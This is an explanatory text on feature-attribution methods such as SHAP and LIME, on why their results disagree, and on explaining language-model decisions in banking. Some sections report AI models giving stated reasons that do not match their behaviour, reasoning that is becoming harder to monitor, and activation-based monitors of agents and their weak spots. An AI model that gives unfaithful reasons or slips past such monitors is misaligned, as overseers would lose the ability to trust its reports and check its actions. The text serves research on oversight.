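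Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree mainly because they test different claims. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on these features, that these features were enough to cause it, or that they account for the largest shares of the score. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

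Suppose the lender can name only two reasons. Shapley values split the 4 equally between history and credit use, so the letter names late payments and recent applications. Ranking the features by the effect of removing each one alone would put history and credit use first, with 4 each. Removing late payments together with either history or credit use lowers the log-odds by 7, the largest drop for any pair. The three methods therefore lead to different letters, even though the model is fully understood. If the record of credit use was a mistake, the first letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

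The lender can't choose between these letters by measuring more accurately, so it has to decide what the letter is for and choose the test to match. Shanklin and colleagues conclude more firmly that the background data should be an approved applicant, preferably one close to the approval threshold, because a refusal letter explains why the lender did not approve the application. They leave open how to treat interactions.

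## Why explanations of the same decision can disagree

The three competing letters came from one model that the lender understood completely. With a real model, a data scientist usually encounters the problem when two charts show different main reasons for the same decision. The charts may differ because two methods calculated different quantities, a method drew random samples, the background data changed, or somebody retrained the model. More computing time reduces the effect of random sampling but does little about the other causes.

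### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They judged disagreement by checking whether the methods gave the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and showed each one pushing the prediction in the same direction. They didn't compare the values themselves because 24 of them thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable.

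Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The table shows the results for the refused applicant, using the top two features (k = 2). All the values were positive. LIME ranked high debt first, as did SHAP with approved applicants as the background, but SHAP with the ten-person background ranked missed payments first.

| Measure | What it calculates | LIME and SHAP (ten people) | LIME and SHAP (approved applicants) |
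|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 1 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 |
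| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0 | 1 |

LIME agrees perfectly with one SHAP explanation but ranks the features in the opposite order from the other. Knowing that two explanations come from LIME and SHAP is therefore not enough to predict whether they will conflict.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods on four datasets. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found. The COMPAS dataset covers 4,937 criminal defendants and has seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. For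 news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.

The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

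On COMPAS, the gradient methods split into two groups that disagreed strongly. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The first two methods measure how sensitive the model's output is to each feature near the person's current values, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. These measures can differ when the output levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that such conflict is expected, and that disagreement is informative only when both methods use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way.

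Few practitioners seem to check this. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of charts for COMPAS defendants to 25 people, about half of them from universities. When the charts disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the chart matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because people may reject a chart that looks wrong when it has revealed a fault in the model. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The study is small and dates from 2022, so it is better evidence that practitioners had no standard practice then than of what banks do now.

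### Random sampling

LIME runs the model on randomly altered versions of a case, and these can differ between runs. The refused applicant's two problems, missed payments and high debt, have only four possible combinations. If a run never included missed payments without high debt, the fitted line would assign 0.26 to missed payments and 0.10 to high debt. If it never included high debt without missed payments, the line would assign 0.06 to missed payments and 0.30 to high debt, making high debt the main reason instead. A run with thousands of samples would include all four combinations, but with 30 features it would cover only a tiny share of the possibilities.

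*Green LIME* (2025) notes that LIME's results vary unless the user sets a random seed, the number that fixes the software's random draws. A seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, since LIME repeats the same draws. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys attempts to reduce the variation itself, including S-LIME, which estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.

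LIME is usually noisier than SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. When the experiment replaced exact ages with age bands, LIME's values mostly changed less than they already varied from run to run, so LIME may have looked robust only because its noise hid the effect of the change.

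SHAP's explanations also vary when it uses a random sample of background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes a German Credit applicant whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad risk. One SHAP run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. Another run, on the same model and applicant, listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

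The researchers explained each case five times with KernelSHAP, using 100 background cases each time. For the neural network on German Credit, the usual top feature came first in at least about 96% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it came first in only 70%, and two runs on the same borrower gave different top features 43% of the time. The SHAP values changed very little between runs, so several features probably had values close enough for a small change to reorder them.

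A lender can measure this variation by repeating the calculation and recording how often each feature ranks first. In one setup, explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds each. At that rate, five runs would take less than a minute per refusal. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so it doesn't need repeated runs if the background data stays fixed.

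### Different background data

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but a different kind of background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, as when missed payments and high debt swapped places in the earlier example. Users often reduce noise by summarising the background with K-Means, which groups similar cases and represents each group by its average. This makes repeated explanations much more alike, but it can also change the quantity being estimated.

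However, they may no longer match explanations based on all the training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested this on a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit. The top three features differed substantially from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons using K-Means, but in only 6% using random samples. A bank that tested only for repeatability would choose K-Means, and might then consistently report reasons based on a comparison nobody intended.

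### Correlated features and equally accurate models

Suppose every past borrower who missed card payments also missed loan payments. One training run might produce a model that uses only card payments, and another a model that uses only loan payments. The two models would make the same predictions for all these borrowers. SHAP, computed in a way that breaks the correlation between the two inputs, would attribute the first model's predictions entirely to card payments and the second's entirely to loan payments. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model.

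Many different models can have similar accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one found. For *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), researchers generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained several accurate models on them. The models' SHAP values differed, and sometimes the order of feature importance did too.

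Boosted trees can turn a nearly arbitrary choice between features into a large difference in importance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) attributes this to each new tree correcting the errors of earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on card payments, the errors that remain make later trees slightly more likely to split on card payments too, and the advantage grows over thousands of trees. In the paper's experiments, a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible importance rankings of the nine approaches compared.

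*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when models differ in which of two features they rely on more. A stable ranking is the same for all the models, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If one model relies more on card payments and another relies more on loan payments, a stable and complete ranking has to put the same feature ahead for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. Allowing ties solves the problem. The lender could report missed payments on cards or loans as one reason, without claiming that either mattered more.

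*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest predictors kept fairly stable ranks, while the ranks of other features shifted. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background data on small datasets, and less on large ones. A lender with few past loans should therefore check how much retraining changes its explanations before it spends money on more precise SHAP values.

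### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Even if a lender fixes the model, the background data and the random samples, a SHAP value may not show how the prediction would change if the applicant's details changed. In a model whose only feature is income, the SHAP value for income is the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If these are 0.40 and 0.10, the value is 0.30, whether a slightly higher income would lower the predicted risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

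Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem extends to models with many features. Their theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property introduced earlier with integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

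The theorem also makes two assumptions about the model and data:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and the background includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

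Suppose a user wants to tell from an attribution whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the risk. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models in which the risk rises, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all models in which it falls. Under the two assumptions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on each, which also adds up to 1, so the attribution can't guarantee better results than guessing. The proof shows that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. In the income example, the model can behave in any way near the applicant, because adjusting its predictions for people with very different incomes can bring the average to 0.10.

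This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about every model. It also does not show that SHAP miscalculates its own quantity, since the values still divide up the difference from the average. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the attributions recover correctly, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Strictly, the theorem also does not cover yes-or-no features like those in the lending example, or boosted trees, whose predictions move in steps. However, Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, and a large set of trees can come close to a straight line.

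They also tested whether the problem occurs in practice, using neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. One task was to tell from an attribution whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and another was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

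Their alternative is to run the model many times with altered inputs. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the limit on how steeply the output can change is known. A lender needs only one run to answer a narrower question, such as whether £5,000 less debt would reverse a refusal.

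### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already given a small example of misleading advice. A model calculates a score from one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The feature x averages 0 across the population, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is also 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for them is +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, and any change in x would lower it, though they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

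A second objection is that duplicating a feature can change the explanation without changing the predictions. With correlations kept, the refused applicant's values were 0.2445 for missed payments and 0.0495 for high debt. If the lender's data contain a second column that always matches high debt, missed payments get 0.228 and each debt column gets 0.033, so debt's total rises by a third to 0.066. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore get different figures for a sensitive feature, depending on whether they counted a closely correlated feature separately.

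Shapley values can also hide differences between features that interact. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one has a much larger value than the rest. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that for some models, exact Shapley values rank a feature irrelevant to the prediction above a relevant one.

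Kumar and colleagues also question the comparison with an average. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but there may be no applicant whose predicted risk equals the average. Using a specific reference case helps, though the SHAP values still combine the effects of many hypothetical changes and don't correspond to any one action. These objections apply most strongly to giving applicants SHAP values as advice. They are less serious for a developer who uses the values to decide which features to investigate, because the next test can show that the suspicion was wrong.

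### How far the disagreement can be reduced

Comparing the settings resolves some conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output using the same features, and then comparing how they treat missing features. For the refused applicant, this would show that LIME and SHAP ranked the two problems differently because they compared the applicant with different people. Recording the settings also lets a validator repeat the calculation independently. This matters because a model's owner can make its explanations misleading. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list misleading explanations among the known weaknesses of these techniques.

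*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that documentation should also state what a reader may conclude from an explanation. In one of its examples, people of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs, so one person's value revealed little about how the model used age. The paper proves that SHAP values are informative about a model's behaviour if they are guaranteed to be stable for similar cases. This partly answers Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem allows models to behave very erratically. But lenders rarely have such a guarantee for the models they use.

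Another approach is to train the model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training. This would help a bank avoid conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the bank would still need to test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

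Averaging explanations across models works well against the instability that comes from retraining. Caraker and colleagues trained 200 boosted-tree models with varied settings, kept the accurate ones, selected up to 30 that used the features differently, and averaged their SHAP values. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the overall feature rankings from repeated runs. On artificial data with strongly correlated features, stability rose from 0.958 for a single model to 0.977. On a breast cancer dataset in which many features measure nearly the same thing, it rose much more, from 0.376 to 0.925. Retraining one model with different random seeds and averaging the results achieved about 0.86 on the cancer data and matched the full procedure on the artificial data.

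The averaged values describe a group of models, but the lender may have used a single model to refuse the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation that credits only that feature is legitimate. A lender could remove the mismatch by basing its decisions on the average of the models' predictions. With the same background data and output scale, the SHAP values of the averaged model equal the average of the separate models' values, so the explanation would be more stable and faithful to the model used for the decision.

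## Explaining language models in regulated firms

A lender can average the SHAP values of 30 credit models because it owns the models and each returns a single number. A language model, however, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often runs on another company's computers.

Suppose the mortgage lender asks a language model to read 3,000 words of letters and bank statements and recommend whether to lend. If each word is a feature, the number of possible sets of words has 904 digits, so KernelSHAP can sample almost none of them. Removing words can also change the meaning of the words that remain. For example, removing "not" from "She has not missed a payment" turns it into evidence against the applicant.

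SHAP also needs a number to explain. The lender could use the probability that the model's next word is "refuse", but the model might write "decline" instead, and its recommendation may contain a dozen separate claims. Integrated gradients requires access to the network's internals, which vendors of hosted models rarely give. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, but the lender pays for every run.

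For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME, mostly on models that classify text. One interviewee found these methods helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected a claim. But 11 of the 15 said their explanation methods were insufficient for their goals, and the industry experts described the usual methods as infeasible for large language models.

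### Attribution to words and documents

Attribution is more practical when each feature is a whole passage of text. Many firms use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to the model. Ten passages have only 1,024 possible subsets. An attribution tool removes a passage, reruns the model and scores the passage by how much less likely the original answer becomes. A validator can check these scores with the same deletion tests used for tabular data.

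A language model usually writes its source citations as part of its answer, so they may not show what the answer was based on. For example, a model might cite a bank's lending policy for a recommendation it would have made without seeing the policy. That citation doesn't faithfully explain the model's behavior, but an employee can still open the policy and check whether it supports the recommendation.

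*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two user studies in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

### The model's own reasons

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe how it reached its answer. A tester can check whether the reasons help predict what the model does when the facts change. If the model recommends refusing an applicant and gives missed payments as the reason, removing them from the file should affect the recommendation, and changing the applicant's sex should not.

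*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used five other models as predictors and found that explanations helped them predict a model's behaviour. However, about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from two small open-weight models, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although its explanation had led every predictor to expect otherwise.

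The 7% excludes explanations that misled only some of the predictors, so the share that could mislead a reader is probably higher. A bank would need to measure the rate on its own cases because results varied considerably between datasets.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model uses it as input when producing the next words. Testers can alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask for an answer with no written steps, and if the model still answers correctly, it did not need to write them down.

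Newer models rely less on writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A bank that upgrades its model could therefore get better answers but a less informative record of how the model reached them.

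### Internal activations

Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to inspect a model's activations, the numbers that its network calculates while processing text. One activation often reflects several unrelated concepts, so researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list h, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

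h = ReLU(W₁x + b), x′ = W₂h

Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second keeps most entries of h at or near zero, so that each remaining entry, called a feature, is more likely to represent one concept. A language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "financial news related to the stock market" is an informed guess.

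Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, tried this approach on financial tasks in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). They described their work as the first of its kind in finance as far as they knew, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed the approach for financial services. Their views are not necessarily the bank's.

In one experiment, researchers flagged loan text when features related to bias made up a large share of active features. A sentence calling a single mother high-risk scored 0.41, and one blaming high default rates among female entrepreneurs scored 0.36. A neutral sentence about a stable job and a good credit score still scored 0.28. The researchers published scores for only five sentences, which they wrote themselves, so the gap may not appear in real applications.

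They also made a model retrieve source documents whenever finance-related features fell below 20% of total activation. When they asked about the filing deadline for a US company report, the model answered four business days both with and without retrieval. In this example, retrieval added detail and a citation but did not correct the main fact. The trigger detects whether a model is processing financial concepts, and a model can process them and still give a wrong answer.

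Testing whether a feature affects a model's output requires changing the feature. When the researchers raised a feature labelled as credit risk, the number of "very positive" statements that the model classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. This is evidence that the feature affects the output, but not that the label fully describes the feature.

### Monitoring agents at Barclays

In a second paper with the same main title, Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied the method to agents, which can use tools such as a market data service or an email program. The monitor reads the activations just before each step and converts them into sparse features z. A simple classifier, called a probe, then estimates the probability that the step needs a tool:

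p = σ(w · z + b)

Here, σ converts the total into a probability, and w and b come from training. Another probe rates the next tool action as low, medium or high risk. A bank could use the ratings to decide whether to allow an action, send it to a person for review or block it.

The researchers trained the probes on public data from NVIDIA and tested them on similar data and on a different benchmark. They also tried probes that read the raw activations directly:

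| Share correct | GPT-OSS 20B, sparse features | GPT-OSS 20B, raw activations | Gemma 3 27B, sparse features | Gemma 3 27B, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, similar data | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, similar data | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | 87.6% | 84.7% | 77.7% | 81.9% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | 46.6% | 52.2% | 43.7% | 52.9% |

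The first row is the best evidence that the method works, because only about half of those steps needed a tool, so guessing would score about 50%. In a replay, the GPT-OSS probe also flagged about 258 of the 343 steps where the agent failed to use a tool it needed.

The other high scores are less impressive. In the GPT-OSS test on similar data, 876 of 987 actions were low-risk, so rating every action as low-risk would score 88.8%. The probe with sparse features caught 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. On the new benchmark, the agents' reported error rates imply that about 88% of steps needed a tool, so a monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have done as well as the best probe. In one trading example from this benchmark, the risk probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including looking up account information, although only placing the order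 was high-risk.

Raw activations usually gave better predictions, but the researchers prefer sparse features because staff can see which ones triggered a warning. When they deleted the top ten features for GPT-OSS, the probe's decision reversed on 4 of 10 steps. Deleting 200 features for Gemma reversed it on 1 of 10 steps. These deletions show what the monitor depended on, but the researchers did not test whether the same features control the agent's actions.

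*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the system as a research setup. The system also requires open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, by the Barclays researchers, points out that a firm using closed models has to rely on the provider to inspect activations.

Researchers still seem far from being able to explain a language model completely from its activations. Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities from fully understanding networks towards more immediate safety problems. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

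### Turning SHAP values into prose

A lender can also give a language model the narrower job of putting its credit model's SHAP values into words. The lender can then check the text against those values. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) write in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that financial institutions are experimenting with such text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers, but warn that the text can be plausible without being faithful to the credit model.

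In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave language models an applicant's details, the averages for accepted applicants and the three largest SHAP values. For one applicant in the German Credit data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the length of the loan counted most against the application. The applicant had asked for 48 months, and accepted applicants averaged around 18.

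Software can check much of an explanation written by a language model. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table, and another sends corrections back to the model. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which uses education data, also requires the contributions to add up to the prediction and every number in the text to be traceable.

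A false explanation can still pass a check of its ranks, signs and values against SHAP. Suppose the text states that high debt caused the refused applicant's missed payments, and that the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The ranks, signs and values may all match the ten-person SHAP results, but SHAP provides no evidence that the debt caused the missed payments. Language models may be especially prone to this error here because these narratives are meant to connect features into a story of cause and effect.

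The text can also describe a different comparison group from the one used to compute the values. If the lender ranks the reasons against the ten-person background but quotes averages for accepted applicants, the letter will list missed payments first, even though high debt ranks first against accepted applicants.

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. The models made plausible but false statements about particular feature values. Because some of those values were more common in certain social groups, the explanations were less accurate for some groups than for others. When the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively.

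The credit model never used these characteristics, so an audit of its predictions and SHAP values would miss differences that arose when the language model wrote the explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the characteristics mostly removed the others, so a lender would need to do both.

*NEURON* (2026) measured how much a clinical system's text explanations left out. The features mentioned in the text covered 94.2% of the total size of the SHAP values, so about 6% was missing. The text scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. Coverage does not measure false additions, so a text could have high coverage and still contain invented reasons.

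*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written descriptions to seven types of explanation chart, including SHAP, LIME and saliency maps. On a five-point scale, readers' ratings of their understanding rose by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. People with less experience of such charts gained more. Trust rose because readers felt they understood more, a feeling that a clear but inaccurate description could also produce.

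### When a fluent reason is an explanation

Language models write fluently whether or not the reasons they give are true, so fluency is poor evidence that a reason is true. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people in a loan-approval game often equated understandable decisions with fair ones. The sample was moderate in size and participants reported their own trust, but the result suggests that a well-written refusal could discourage an applicant from challenging a bad decision.

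A reason explains a model's decision if it correctly describes what the decision depended on. The lender can test this by changing the fact named in the letter and running the model again, several times if it is a language model, since its answers can vary. A reason that fails the test may still be a good argument for the decision, for example because it correctly applies the lender's policy, but it doesn't explain the model's recommendation.

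### Citations, logs and human sign-off

Firms can check and defend an answer without knowing how the model produced it. In 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable. How easily they could understand a tool affected whether they trusted it, used it and could defend its results. Citations, logs and human approval can meet some of these needs, but there is little published evidence of how often firms accept each one in place of an explanation.

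A log can record the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version, each tool call and the answer. This lets a bank reconstruct what happened, but automatic checks of these logs can be weak. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number no tool had returned. In a replay of recorded GPT-4o mini runs, withholding answers after a second error was not significantly better than withholding them at random. When the researchers gave the agent the correct format for its tool inputs, most of these errors disappeared and the monitor did worse than random.

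Human sign-off makes a named person responsible, but that person may not have time to check every answer closely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to rank its answers to financial questions, so that staff can review the most doubtful ones first. The ranking helps most with answers in which the model appears confident, and with errors in calculation or sign. *Confidently Wrong* tests it only on numerical answers from three fairly small models. A bank that rents a closed model can't see the activations, so it would have to rank answers by the probabilities the model gave to each word, if the vendor supplies them, or by the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

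## When trust in a model's decision is justified

A bank employee who signs off on a model's answer needs a reason to believe it. A convincing explanation and a good test record can both make the employee more confident, but they are different kinds of evidence. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the bank needs both, and about whether an explanation added after training is good evidence at all.

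### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2020) defines trusting a model as believing that it will behave in a particular way and accepting the risk that it won't. A loan officer who relies on a credit score, for example, risks lending to somebody who defaults. The paper calls the expected behaviour a contract. Predicting defaults accurately is one contract and treating racial groups equally is another, so an officer can trust a model to do one but not the other. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can behave as the contract requires.

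People's trust in a model can differ from how trustworthy it is. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes both trust and trustworthiness from trusting behaviour. For instance, an officer might follow a model's advice only because the bank requires it.

Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a change in the model's abilities would change the trust. A bank officer who trusts a credit model because its charts are clear and attractive would trust a much worse model just as much if the bank swapped it in and kept the charts. That officer's trust is unwarranted, even if the original model was excellent. An officer who relied on the model's monthly error figures would notice the change, so that officer's trust is warranted.

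A saliency map that fails the randomisation test can't justify trust in a model's decision, however sensible it looks, because a clinician would still be confident in the map if the model's weights were replaced with random values.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reaches its output and finding that this agrees with one's own view of good reasoning. Explanations can support this kind of trust. Extrinsic trust, which testing supports, comes from the model's behaviour, much as a patient might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

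### One decision or the whole model

An officer has to act on a single decision, and a model's overall test record can be a poor guide to it. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the model judges 90% of the salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of the self-employed ones. An officer who knows this can rely on the model for salaried applicants, even though overall it does no better than guessing.

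A model's good overall record doesn't always justify trusting its decision about a particular person. Suppose 4% of a lender's applicants have recently moved to the country, and the lender's model is right 95% of the time overall but only 30% of the time for this group. The lender can justify using the model in general, but an officer reviewing a recent arrival's application has good reason to ignore it.

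The lender needs to know how often the model is right to trust it in general, but the officer can trust a particular decision only with information that distinguishes the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. An explanation may or may not supply that information.

### The argument from explanation to trust

The reasoning that leads from an explanation to trust in a decision needs four premises:

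1. The explanation is faithful to what the model computed.
2. The person reading it understands it.
3. The information in it is relevant to whether the decision is correct.
4. If the decision were wrong, the explanation would probably reveal the error.

Premise 1 is hard to establish because tests of faithfulness often disagree, and many practitioners don't run them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 24% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. But counterfactuals do meet the premise, and so does TreeSHAP, given the way it has chosen to treat absent features.

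Premise 2 requires more than a simple display. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree for a task that needs expert knowledge. A layperson can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches make sense, and so gains no intrinsic trust. A new loan officer may be in the same position when reading a chart that shows the age of a mortgage lowering the risk of default.

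A faithful and clear explanation can still fail premise 3. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably take it as support for that label. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

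Premise 4 is the hardest to meet. Explanations reveal some errors well, such as the reliance on snow in the model that told wolves from huskies, but they do badly when the decision is wrong and the reasons look sensible. If a credit agency had recorded another person's missed payments against an applicant, SHAP would correctly name missed payments as the main reason for the refusal, and the officer would see nothing unusual. The officer would also see nothing unusual if missed payments no longer predicted default as well as they did when the lender trained the model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study with 3,735 case reviews, found that explanations based on Shapley values raised reviewers' confidence but not their accuracy.

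Some useful signals meet premise 4 without explaining the model's decision. For example, a confidence score that is usually high when the model is right and low when it is wrong helps an officer decide when to rely on the model. A faithful explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for justified trust in a decision.

### How much a plausible explanation should change confidence

Suppose a bank's fraud model is right about 85% of the payments it examines. An analyst reads an explanation of each decision and judges whether it looks plausible. When the model is right, the explanation looks plausible 90% of the time. Let w be the share of wrong decisions whose explanations also look plausible. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model is right when its explanation looks plausible:

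P(right | plausible) = (0.85 × 0.90) / (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × w)

If w is 80%, this chance is 86.4%, barely above the 85% that the analyst could have assumed without reading anything. If w is 30%, it is 94.4%. The table shows what happens with 1,000 payments, of which the model gets 150 wrong:

| | w = 80% | w = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions with a plausible explanation | 765 | 765 |
| Wrong decisions with a plausible explanation | 120 | 45 |
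| Chance the model is right after a plausible explanation | 86.4% | 94.4% |
| Chance the model is right after an implausible explanation | 73.9% | 44.7% |
| Payments with an implausible explanation | 115 | 190 |
| Errors among those payments | 30 | 105 |

An implausible explanation changes the analyst's confidence much more than a plausible one does. If w is 30%, rechecking the 190 payments with implausible explanations would catch 105 of the 150 errors, compared with about 29 for 190 random payments. If w is 80%, rechecking the 115 payments with implausible explanations would catch only 30 errors, compared with about 17 for 115 random payments. In the second case, the model would still be right about most of the 115 payments, so an analyst who overruled it on all of them would create more errors than they fixed.

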